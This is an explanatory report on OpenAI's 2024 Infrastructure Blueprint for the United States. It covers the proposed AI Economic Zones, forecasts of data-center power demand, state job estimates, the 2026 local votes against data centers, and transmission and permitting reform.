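# OpenAI's 2024 Infrastructure Blueprint for the United States: AI Economic Zones, the power buildout and the North American Compact

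## The document, its origins and its assumptions about AI

On 13 November 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a four-page policy paper with the title *OpenAI's Infrastructure Blueprint for the US*. In it OpenAI (2024) asked the federal government and the states to speed up the building of data centers, the sites full of computers on which AI runs, and of the power supply they need. It gave two reasons, economic growth at home and competition with China, and made five proposals:

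1. AI Economic Zones: the states and the federal government would together give AI infrastructure faster permits.
2. A National Transmission Highway Act: Congress would provide the authority and the money for new power lines, fiber-optic cable and gas pipelines.
3. Government backstops: the government would promise to buy energy, or lower lenders' risk in other ways, so that private investors pay for expensive energy projects.
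4. A North American Compact for AI: the countries of the Western Hemisphere would ease access to capital, supplies and talent.
5. Use of the Navy's nuclear expertise: builders of small civilian reactors would draw on what the US Navy knows from running its submarines.

AI data centers hold very large numbers of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. The industry calls the computing power these chips supply "compute." AI companies need it both to train a model and to run it each time somebody uses it. Engineers size a data center by the electrical power it draws, measured for the largest ones in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. In *OpenAI pitched White House on need of massive 5GW data center buildout*, Ghaffary equated 5 GW with the power consumption of almost 3 million homes.

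### From a newspaper article to a blueprint

The unsigned blueprint came from OpenAI's Global Affairs team under Chris Lehane, a former Clinton White House aide and Airbnb executive who joined the company in August 2024. Before joining, he had advised OpenAI and helped Sam Altman return as chief executive after the board removed him in November 2023. In an early interview, Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"*, he compared AI to the public works of the New Deal.

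Altman had already made the blueprint's argument in July 2024, when he wrote in the Washington Post that the world would get either a "democratic" AI, led by the US and its allies, or an authoritarian one. He said there was "no third option", a phrase OpenAI repeated in nearly everything it published on the subject that autumn. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, listed the four steps Altman wanted: security measures to protect the American lead, much more infrastructure, a policy on export controls and foreign investment, and international norms for developing and deploying AI. The blueprint mostly develops the second step and covers a little of the third.

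In September, after a White House meeting with Altman and other technology executives, OpenAI gave officials *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), a report on what very large data centers would do for the economy. The report became public in November, when OpenAI attached it to a letter to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, and the trade outlet DatacenterDynamics wrote it up. The letter is dated 4 November, the day before the presidential election (OpenAI, 2024). Eight days after the election, Lehane launched the blueprint at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

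The text had changed slightly by then. In September OpenAI promised a "modernized, cleaner energy grid" and compared the stakes to those of the New Deal. In the blueprint, the grid is only "modernized" and the New Deal comparison is gone, though the first proposal still includes solar and wind farms. The edits suited a change of audience. NDTV's *OpenAI Says US Allies Should Partner On AI To Take On China* (2024) reported Lehane as saying that the company had spent a lot of time with both the Biden administration and Trump's team.

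### From better models to gigawatts

The blueprint does not estimate how much power AI will need. The reasoning behind its power buildout is scattered across companion documents and runs roughly as follows. AI models improve as their developers add compute and data. Altman made this claim in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", and VentureBeat quoted him as writing that the relation holds "to a shocking degree of precision". Compute requires chips and electricity, and a country can add chips faster than it can add power plants and the lines to connect them, so power sets the limit. OpenAI wrote in the blueprint that the US needs "energy above all" to keep its lead.

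The first link was a fair description of the previous decade, but it does not specify how much a model improves per gigawatt. A government would want to know that before reorganizing its permitting around the answer. In September, OpenAI wrote only that a 5 GW campus would meet projected requirements, judging by "computational demand trends for frontier AI models", and it did not publish those trends.

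The paper describes a single 5 GW site that would hold 2 million GPUs in 30 million square feet and cost $100 billion. It would bring in $40 billion a year against about $28 billion in costs. The investment works out at $50,000 per GPU, and the power at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and everything else. The power figure is plausible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, which would make these chips of about one kilowatt each. The size of the site is less plausible. Microsoft's data centers worldwide had a combined capacity of 5 GW at the start of 2024, according to DatacenterDynamics, and an OpenAI source told the outlet that the 5 GW figure for the site was "illustrative" of the scale needed and not definitive. The rest of the paper estimates the jobs and growth that such a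 site would bring to each of twelve states.

Lehane quoted these numbers loosely at the launch. In the transcript, CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024), he put the annual revenue of a 5 GW site at about $20 billion, half the report's figure. He also said the report "documented" a need for "pretty close to 50 gigawatts of energy" by 2030, but it did not. The only figure near 50 GW in the report is a Goldman Sachs estimate, which it cites, that US data center growth through 2030 would require 47 GW of additional capacity.

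In *AI, data centers and the coming US power demand surge*, Davenport, Singer and colleagues (2024) estimated that data centers of every kind, not only those used for AI, would need 47 GW of new power plant capacity. They assumed that 40% of this capacity would be renewable. Because wind and solar farms produce well below their rated capacity on average, 47 GW of plants would serve much less than 47 GW of demand. (Their estimate of transmission costs implies about 28 GW.) They expected AI to make up about 20% of data center power demand in 2030. Worldwide, they expected it to account for about 200 of the 650 terawatt-hours by which annual data center consumption would grow. If the American proportion were similar, AI's share of the 47 GW would be closer to 15 GW.

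The press coverage included none of this. Newsio's *OpenAI to present plans for U.S. AI strategy and an alliance* (2024), a copy of CNBC's report, cites Lehane as saying that the country needs 50 GW to support the AI industry. PYMNTS's *OpenAI 'Blueprint' Calls on US to 'Act Big' on AI* described this as the output of about 50 nuclear reactors. OpenAI had given the government a different figure in its letter of 4 November, *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth*, which said that AI models "may require 100 GW" of new North American power by 2030. OpenAI put forward the two figures within nine days and did not show how it had calculated either.

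### How the forecast has held up

Yet 50 GW now looks like a reasonable guess. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, and Epoch AI estimated that American power demand from AI alone could rise from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year earlier, Lehane's listeners had thought he was making this claim.

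Forecasts for data centers of all kinds have climbed well past Goldman's. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reported that BloombergNEF expected about 118 GW in 2030. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that AI takes nearly half of the capacity in a longer-range BloombergNEF projection; the same share in 2030 would be a little under 60 GW. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, expected data centers to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity, an average of 74 GW. S&P Global's forecast is the highest, at 183 GW, and includes cryptocurrency mining. OpenAI's 100 GW for AI alone still looks high beside most of these.

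All of these are projections, and analysts disagree even about current demand. S&P Global counted 64 GW of grid power going to American data centers in 2025. Goldman Sachs put their share of peak summer demand that year at 4.1%, which is a little over 30 GW if the national peak is around 800 GW, as OpenAI's letter to the NTIA says. Part of the gap must come from different definitions. For AI alone, Epoch AI calculated that all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would draw about 30 GW, so the US was still some way short of 50 GW.

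OpenAI's own buildout is harder to place on this scale than its announcements suggest. Its data center program, Stargate, first appeared in press reports in March 2024 as a possible 5 GW project with Microsoft. In January 2025 OpenAI announced it with other partners, at a planned $500 billion, and committed to securing 10 GW in the US by 2029. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), dated 29 April, OpenAI said it had already secured more than 10 GW and had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. It did not define "secured" or state how much of that capacity was running. It named one working site, at Abilene in Texas, where it had trained its model GPT‑5.5. The statement is good evidence that a single company could line up a fifth of Lehane's national total in fifteen months, but it does not show how much power anyone was using.

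OpenAI's requests have grown too. In a later paper, OpenAI called for a national project to build 100 GW of new energy capacity every year.

### The objection from efficiency

The weakest step in the reasoning is the second, from compute to power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at the time. DeepSeek had said the final training run of R1's base model cost less than $6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, but if a good model could cost so little to train, the case for building $100 billion campuses seemed doubtful.

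Davenport and colleagues recounted that data centers' workload nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019 while their electricity use stayed flat, because machines became about 15% more efficient each year and companies moved their computing into large, well-run facilities. By 2020–22 the annual efficiency gain had fallen to 1 or 2%, and electricity use rose again. The analysts thought future power use would depend on what limits buyers of AI servers. If buyers want a fixed amount of computing, better chips mean fewer servers and less power. If they have a fixed budget, they spend it on more productive machines. If nothing limits them, they buy as many new servers as they would have bought of the old ones, and power use rises the most.

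OpenAI's position is close to the last of these. In its April 2026 statement, the company argued that cheaper AI attracts more users, whose use pays for more infrastructure. Economists know this pattern from nineteenth-century Britain, where coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. Events so far have supported OpenAI's position. S&P Global had forecast 58 GW of grid power for the end of 2025 and later found 64 GW. Goldman Sachs' *AI/DATA CENTER POWER DEMAND* (2026) raised the bank's forecast of growth between 2023 and 2030 to 220%, from 160% in the report that OpenAI had cited. DeepSeek's model did not slow the growth. But AI companies build ahead of demand, so these figures reflect expected sales as well as current use, and a few disappointing years could still open a gap between the two.

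### What kind of technology the blueprint describes

OpenAI compares AI to electricity, calling it "as foundational a technology" and predicting that its benefits will spread as widely. Lehane told the CSIS audience that ChatGPT was a ten-speed bicycle for the brain and that motorcycles, eventually rocket-powered ones, were on the way. In this view, AI is a tool that steadily improves, demand for it rises every year, and the open question is which country builds the machinery.

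The blueprint does not mention superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that OpenAI has always described as its goal. It also does not discuss testing models for safety or the possibility that people might lose control of them. The only safeguard in its four pages concerns data centers in the Persian Gulf, which it says should come with "appropriate measures to safeguard technology".

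The blueprint quotes "The Intelligence Age" for its line about a path "paved with compute, energy, and human will". It does not mention that Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded in the same essay that the story would "not be an entirely positive" one, or that he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years. Counted from September 2024, that period ends in early 2030, the year for which Lehane was forecasting power demand.

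Leaving out safety is defensible in a short paper about permits and power lines, especially as OpenAI deals with the subject elsewhere, but the paper also called the buildout a national security imperative and promised an AI "shaped by democratic values", so it could have briefly mentioned the technology's risks too. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had already made a similar complaint about Altman's July program. Its *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) said the program showed a wish for government money and contained no concrete safety proposals. OpenAI later spoke more openly about the technology, and by April 2026 it was describing Stargate as the means to deliver "the benefits of AGI".

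### First reactions

The sharpest doubts came before the launch, when news of the 5 GW campus got out in September 2024. Joe Dominguez, who runs the nuclear operator Constellation Energy, told Bloomberg's Ghaffary that, "as an engineer", he did not believe it was feasible, and certainly not in time to matter for national security. His company sells power to data centers, so he had no obvious reason to dismiss the idea. John Ketchum of NextEra Energy was milder, saying that a 5 GW site would take some work to find, though some places in the US had room for 1 GW. In *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* (Meyer, 2024), Alex de Vries, who studies the energy use of technology, pointed out that data centers run continuously. A grid may have spare power between peaks, but he asked how many could supply a second Miami "all the time".

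The doubters were right about the grid in 2024 but less accurate about the pace of change. Since the middle of that year, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, the largest site would grow from 1 GW to 5 GW in about two years.

Coverage of the blueprint was brief and mostly neutral. NDTV called it OpenAI's most detailed public suggestions so far. Semafor liked the idea of Navy reactors best. DatacenterDynamics mentioned, without comment, that Altman was an investor in Oklo, a reactor company with several data center deals. It considered the viability of 5 GW sites still unknown.

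Some reporters raised the question of self-interest. In FedScoop's *OpenAI's new policy blueprint for AI imagines a role for government*, Rebecca Heilweil wrote that companies like OpenAI were using a period of unsettled policy to push for projects that would benefit them. Axios had made a similar point about Lehane, who told the outlet that if OpenAI succeeds, democratic societies succeed "by definition". It compared this to the General Motors chief's belief that what was good for the country was good for his company, and vice versa. The harshest version of this criticism came from the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, but he was writing about a different, longer document that OpenAI published in January 2025 and that repeated several of the November proposals. He found its rhetoric cynical, noted that it ignored every downside risk, and concluded that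 OpenAI wanted public money and no enforced constraints. He also agreed with most of its actual requests, especially those on electricity.

OpenAI argues that the public needs this buildout as much as the company does. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes Altman's warning that without enough infrastructure AI will be scarce, something "that wars get fought over" and "mostly a tool for rich people". This is a serious argument for building a lot of compute, since scarce compute does go to whoever can pay most for it. But it does not show that taxpayers should carry part of the risk, or that a larger supply would reach the public on good terms. The blueprint's wording on public access is tentative. States "could require" a share of the compute for their universities, and the government "could direct" some funding to training. OpenAI commits itself in the four pages only to working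 with lawmakers to bring the proposals about.

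## AI Economic Zones: faster permits and a share of the computing power

The compute for universities is part of the first of the five proposals, the joint state and federal AI Economic Zones. The blueprint describes the zones in three sentences and includes data centers under the general term "AI infrastructure". OpenAI expected the zones' faster permits to help with building new solar arrays and wind farms and returning unused nuclear reactors to service. Two months earlier, Microsoft had agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which Constellation planned to restart.

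In return for subsidizing a project, a state could require the company to reserve some of the new computing power for public universities. The universities would use it for research labs and "developer hubs" suited to local industry. OpenAI's example was a hub in Kansas for applying AI to farming.

Lehane described a slightly different trade at the launch. According to DatacenterDynamics, he said states would speed up permits and their communities would get a portion of the compute, for local startups and businesses as well as universities. A state that grants quick permits but no money would be entitled to a share under Lehane's version but not under the written one.

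Neither version specifies how large the share would be, how long it would last or who would pay to run the machines. OpenAI also didn't name any law that would have to change, which is a large gap because no single authority controls permitting in the United States. A data center on private land mainly needs approval from local zoning boards and state environmental agencies. The federal government licenses reactors, but it reviews other projects mostly when they need federal land, money or permits. The written proposal leaves out towns and counties, though an OpenAI opinion article in The Hill included local government among the founders of a zone.

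Even a 1 percent share of the 2 million GPUs in OpenAI's hypothetical 5 GW campus would be 20,000 GPUs. That is more than thirty times the size of the 600-GPU cluster that the University of Texas at Austin announced in January 2024, which was then among the largest at any university. At the campus's average cost per GPU, the share represents $1 billion of investment. If OpenAI could otherwise have sold the use of those GPUs, it would give up about $400 million a year of the projected $40 billion in annual revenue.

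OpenAI revised the idea within months. It published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), in January 2025, and in the February update local governments and industry help create the zones. The compute share becomes a separate proposal, which would require AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute" whether or not the companies had received a subsidy. On paper this obligation is stronger than the one in November, but "meaningful" is no easier to enforce than "a share". Texas and Pennsylvania join Kansas as examples, with centers for AI in power production and grid resilience.

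The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a different exchange in its "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 GW. The federal government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and AI companies would in return protect their technology from theft. IFP argues that strong security puts a company at a disadvantage against less careful rivals, so the government has to make the spending worthwhile. Compared with OpenAI's zones, IFP's offer less to the host state and more to the country as a whole.

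### The job estimates

OpenAI's economic case for the zones rests on the state-by-state estimates in its September 2024 report. OpenAI made them with IMPLAN, a commercial input-output model. It starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar of output. If A is this table and d is the campus's own spending, the suppliers have to produce Ad, their suppliers A²d, and so on, so total output is d + Ad + A²d + …, with each round smaller than the last. The model also treats households as buyers, since workers spend their wages on rent and groceries, and then converts each industry's output into jobs.

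For Texas the results are:

| | Construction | Operation (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at the campus | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| Jobs at suppliers | 8,378 | 27,933 |
| Jobs from workers' spending | 21,962 | 16,346 |
| Total jobs | 44,340 | 48,279 |
| Labor income | $5.5 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Addition to GDP | $7.1 billion | $20.4 billion |

The estimate of 4,000 permanent jobs is based on a rule of thumb of 80 employees per 100 megawatts. In the model, each of these jobs supports about eleven others. Across the twelve states, total operating jobs range from 31,671 in West Virginia to 48,720 in Michigan.

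OpenAI called its estimates "intentionally low" because they leave out new power plants and chip factories. It also rightly excluded computers, networking equipment and software from the construction estimate, since most of that money leaves the state. But models of this kind assume that prices don't change and that the supply of workers and materials is unlimited. They count a technician who leaves a hospital to work at the data center as a new job, without subtracting the hospital job. OpenAI nevertheless labeled the operating jobs "net new".

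The oddest result is that the campus supports more jobs in operation than during construction. Much of this must come from the $28 billion in annual costs that OpenAI entered into the model without itemizing. Running 5 GW around the clock takes about 44 terawatt-hours a year, which costs $3.5 billion at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Salaries for 4,000 people might add another $1 billion. That leaves well over $20 billion unexplained. If a large part of it pays for replacement chips, or for services from other states, many of the 27,933 supplier jobs would not be in Texas.

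Wages make up only about a fifth of the $20.4 billion GDP figure. GDP also includes profits, and the campus's own profit of roughly $12 billion would go to its owners, wherever they live.

Lehane added to the confusion over the numbers at the launch, where he said 17,000 construction jobs instead of 14,000. He also halved the revenue figure, which would mean the campus lost $8 billion a year. He may have confused revenue with the GDP estimates, several of which are close to $20 billion.

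### Who gains and who carries the risk

The US Chamber of Commerce's technology center estimated in 2017 that a typical large data center brought 1,688 local jobs during the 18 to 24 months of construction and 157 a year afterwards. State and local taxes fell from $9.9 million to $1.1 million. Daniel Goetzel, who used these figures in an analysis for the Harvard Kennedy School, warned that the exact numbers had probably changed since, but he expected the steep drop to hold. OpenAI's Texas estimate has jobs rising by 9% after construction, compared with the 91% fall in the Chamber's estimate. Both organizations favor building data centers, so the gap is harder to attribute to bias.

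Goetzel did not oppose the zones. He thought AI companies' hurry gave communities unusual bargaining power for a limited time, and he wanted them to use it. His breakdown of the deal shows why they would need to. OpenAI would get quick approvals and financial incentives, and would give up a share of computing power that he marked "TBD". Local governments would get construction jobs, tax revenue and the prestige of a well-known partner. In return, they would provide incentives, add demand to an already strained grid and be responsible for anything a rushed review missed. Universities would gain computing power that they could hardly get otherwise, but they might have to share research and data with OpenAI, and could become tied to one company before anyone knows which AI company will win.

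The investment analyst Maxim Manturov told PYMNTS, in *An OpenAI Push for 'Digital Enterprise Zones' May Supercharge US AI Development*, that zones might have to offer tax breaks or grants to attract companies. Texas already exempts data centers from sales tax. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, calculated the exemption's projected cost at about $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

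For a rough estimate of the effect of a single 5 GW campus, suppose three quarters of the $100 billion is spent on equipment. At the state rate of 6.25%, Texas would forgo about $4.7 billion, or nearly $1.2 million for each of the 4,000 permanent jobs at the site. To recover that in computing power, the state would have to ask for almost 5% of the campus. This overstates the loss if the company would otherwise have built in another state, because Texas would then have collected nothing. Defenders of such exemptions usually make this argument. But the risk of losing a project also leads states to bid against each other, which makes it harder for them to demand a share of the GPUs.

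Lehane conceded part of the criticism in Washington Technology's *US 'has to win' the AI innovation race, OpenAI exec says* (2025), where he himself asked whether states "really benefit" from data centers. He said states get some construction jobs, some operating jobs and some revenue, and he wanted them to think of the sites as the start of a larger AI economy. On this view, the university labs and developer hubs make the benefits last after construction ends.

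That hope is reasonable, but it doesn't depend much on where the data center is. A researcher in Kansas can use GPUs in Texas over the internet, and a state could tax the data center normally and buy computing time with the proceeds. Payment in compute makes most sense when GPUs are so scarce that universities cannot afford enough of them. Even then, universities need people who know how to use the GPUs. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2025) that building zones around universities that already specialize in the chosen field would work better than "trying to do it from scratch".

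### Federal land, Ohio and Georgia

The federal government took up the permitting half of the idea. In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease land for very large AI data centers, on condition that developers pay their own costs and bring clean power. President Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with one that dropped the clean-power condition and directed agencies to speed up environmental reviews and open federal sites. The new order covers data center projects with at least $500 million of committed investment, among others. Neither president set up zones jointly with the states, and Trump's order has no provision for developers to give compute in return.

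OpenAI's project in Pike County, Ohio, comes closest to what the blueprint described. SB Energy is developing it partly on private land and partly on cleaned-up land that the Energy Department controls at a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI thanked the Trump administration for helping to redevelop the site. It expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, mostly over the utility AEP's existing lines. It also promised to report yearly on hiring, community investment, water and energy, and to work out an "Ohio Community Compact" with residents.

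OpenAI is designing and developing a site itself in Georgia. Its July 2026 *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* describes a contract with Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, which the utility will deliver in stages between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of serving the site and, when demand is high, to cut its consumption before households run short. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data center*, described the offer as an effort to avoid the local opposition that other projects had met.

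OpenAI has since put its contribution to Effingham County at $80 million on top of taxes, including $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 of the county's students. The $80 million is about 0.25% of the project's cost. OpenAI's Georgia commitments also include access to Codex, its coding tool. Codex is useful, but a university can't train its own models on it the way it could on 20,000 GPUs.

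### The votes of November 2026

Local governments, which are missing from the 2024 text, turned out to have much of the power over data centers. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 21 of the measures in Ohio. Granville, Urbana, Piqua and other towns there banned data centers outright. Four more, including Sunbury, banned any that use over 25 megawatts, which is 0.5% of the power OpenAI's hypothetical campus would use. One Wisconsin community will now hold a vote on every development that costs more than $450 million.

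These places are not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents have already organized. Several of the Illinois measures were also only advisory. But the margins were wide. An organizer told Ruddock that a number of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote. A Bowling Green State University poll from October, which Trapnell cites, found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Voters worried about electricity, water, noise and land use.

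State politics moved the same way. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in construction, and the governor-elect of Texas had urged her opponent to impose one. Ruddock notes that one issue seldom decides a statewide election. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities. OpenAI's assurance to Effingham County that other customers won't pay for its power depends on that commission's rules.

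The industry had spent heavily to prevent this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund whose affiliate campaigned in Ohio.

### A different bargain

Two days after the vote, OpenAI published a National Community Compact for the towns that host its data centers and a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint for lawmakers. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced both. Lehane wrote that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen".

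OpenAI said the pledges were in the works before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*), although the timing suggests a hurried response. The record supports OpenAI's account. On 1 November, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, described the coming compacts, the state legislation and the new name "AI compute campuses", and wrote that Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August. OpenAI had already promised in January, in *Stargate Community*, to pay for its own electricity and grid upgrades.

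*OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) lists OpenAI's commitments. Besides paying for its power, OpenAI will give financial assurances so that other customers do not pay for new lines if it delays or cancels a project. It will draw less power when the grid is under strain. It will publish construction plans, noise projections and expected jobs before building starts. It will not ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, apart from narrow protections for security and trade secrets. Each site will have its own local compact, with annual updates and a contact person for residents.

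OpenAI's policy blueprint asks legislators to limit nondisclosure agreements, require developers to cover their electricity costs, and create incentives for data centers that reduce their demand at peak times. Such laws would require little of OpenAI beyond what it has already promised, and they would bind its competitors too. Some of them have moved in the same direction. Anthropic pledged in February to cover electricity price increases, and Google made a similar promise for a $17 billion site in Wyoming.

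In the zones proposed in 2024, a state was to offer faster permits, and perhaps money, and could ask for compute in return. Under the compact, OpenAI offers money and information and needs the town's consent. Deutscher's account of the terms includes no compute for universities. The new promises are less exciting than a farming lab in Kansas, but they address residents' complaints, and most are easier to check. A county can tell whether OpenAI has published a noise study, but would have had trouble judging whether a share of compute was "meaningful".

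The new name has impressed people less than the terms. In *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them 'compute campuses'* (Sataua, 2026), the brand strategist Allen Adamson said that "you can't rename your way out of a problem" and that "campus" would make people expect a university when they would find a warehouse. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said residents would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their bills. OpenAI's promise about bills would address that last objection if the company keeps it.

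A more practical weakness is the compact's limited reach. Sataua reports that the promise to give residents a say covers future sites that OpenAI owns and operates, while other companies develop much of the infrastructure it uses. In Saline, Michigan, where residents protested in July, Related Digital is building the data center for Oracle and OpenAI. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the expansion would go on regardless of the election, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

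## Transmission lines, naval reactors and government backstops

The blueprint's remaining domestic proposals aim to supply data centers with power. They cover new transmission lines, new reactors and government commitments that would make expensive energy projects easier to finance.

### Why power plants wait

The developer of a new power plant must first request a connection from the grid operator. The operator's engineers then simulate the plant running at full output while nearby lines are heavily loaded. If a line or transformer would overload, the developer usually has to help pay for a bigger one. The projects waiting for these studies and upgrades make up the interconnection queue. Most have not been built, because few banks will lend to a plant without a connection agreement. But even a finished plant can stand idle until the utility completes the line or substation it depends on.

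OpenAI told the NTIA that companies can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, while a transmission line can take ten years or more. The blueprint attributes the delay to "Three P's": planning, permitting and payment. Planning is hard because each grid operator mostly plans for its own region. Permitting is slow because a long line generally needs the consent of every state it crosses. Payment causes disputes because a line benefits customers in several states, and regulators must decide whose bills go up. In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025) gave the example of Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a Midwestern line that took 13 years.

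OpenAI's remedy was a National Transmission Highway Act as ambitious as the 1956 law behind the interstate highways. Besides the power lines, fiber and pipelines, it would cover 5G wireless and a framework for deciding how future AI devices might use the radio spectrum. Congress agreed in 1956 to pay 90% of the interstates' cost, largely from fuel taxes, but OpenAI asked for "new authority and funding" without proposing a sum, a tax or an agency to run the program. It also didn't say who would own the lines, which matters because states own the interstates while private utilities own most of the grid. No bill under that name appears to have reached Congress.

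### The size of the queue

As evidence of the backlog, OpenAI cited "some estimates" of the solar, storage and wind capacity stuck in the queue, without naming a source. The standard count comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. OpenAI's figures are closest to the lab's for the end of 2021, published in *Record amounts of zero-carbon electricity generation and storage now seeking grid interconnection* (2022). The lab's *Grid connection backlog grows by 30% in 2023* (2024) reported far higher numbers seven months before the blueprint appeared. The American Public Power Association has since reported the lab's count for the end of 2025.

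| Capacity in the queue (GW) | Solar | Storage | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, November 2024 | about 700 | 400 | over 200 |
| Berkeley Lab, end of 2021 | 676 | 427 | 247 |
| Berkeley Lab, end of 2023 | 1,080 | 1,030 | 366 |
| Berkeley Lab, end of 2025 | 773 | 749 | 220 |

So OpenAI understated the backlog it complained about, by more than half for storage. The correct figures would have made the problem look bigger, but they wouldn't have added much to the case for new lines, because developers never build most of the capacity they put in the queue. Of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75%.

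For years, requesting a grid connection cost little, so a developer could file several requests and keep the one with the lowest upgrade costs. When a project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it, and the remaining projects may have to pay more for a shared upgrade, which causes further withdrawals. Other projects fail because they lack land, permits, buyers or loans. If 13% of the solar, storage and wind capacity in the queue at the end of 2025 were eventually built, that would add about 225 GW, but over two fifths of it would be storage, which does not generate electricity.

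A shorter queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid is not always a good sign. S&P Global (2026) found that the queue at PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026. PJM had stopped taking new requests in 2022 while it worked through the old ones, and it now gives priority to projects that are ready to build. When it reopened the queue, projects totaling more than 200 GW qualified for study.

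### What took the Highway Act's place

Congress focused on permitting. *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), OpenAI's September sequel to the blueprint, endorsed the SPEED Act, a bill to shorten federal environmental reviews and limit lawsuits over them. The House passed it 221 to 196 that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). Experts told ION Analytics that the bill did not address some of the most persistent obstacles to interstate transmission lines.

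A broader law followed on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) lists provisions that include more federal authority over where certain interstate lines go and a requirement that data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. These address part of permitting and part of payment, but none of the listed provisions would provide the public money for lines that OpenAI had wanted. Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue over its environmental review, down from as much as six years, and work can continue while the agency corrects a flawed review.

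House Democratic leaders said the law "guts the National Environmental Policy Act", CBS News reported in *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). In an earlier letter about the SPEED Act, quoted by Latitude Media, environmental groups called it a "persistent myth" that such reviews are the main cause of delay. The evidence is mixed. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) cites research by Resources for the Future on projects that went through a full environmental impact statement. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects, and those projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the rest. But many projects on private land never need a full statement, and the ones that attract lawsuits may be slower for other reasons. Joule Post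 also notes that the law cannot speed up grid studies.

Data centers also need a grid connection, and authority over it is divided. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission and wholesale power, while the states oversee sales to final customers, which have traditionally included even the largest data centers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Shortly before the blueprint appeared, FERC rejected a plan to let an Amazon data center take up to 480 megawatts from the neighboring Susquehanna nuclear plant, up from 300. Other parties had objected partly over who would pay for the grid, according to Mondaq. EPRI's *Regulatory, Policy, and Technology Trends Digest* (2026) reports that FERC has since ruled unanimously that data centers in PJM's region may locate beside power plants. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to write national rules for connecting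 very large customers, a step OpenAI welcomed.

Companies have also been bypassing the grid. OpenAI told the White House that it was building gas and solar plants at some of its sites. Gas turbines are scarce, however, and in Infrastructure 2.0 OpenAI wanted the government to invoke the Defense Production Act for turbines and transformers. The Act lets the government put chosen buyers first in line. Using it this way would speed up AI projects partly by making utilities and factories wait longer.

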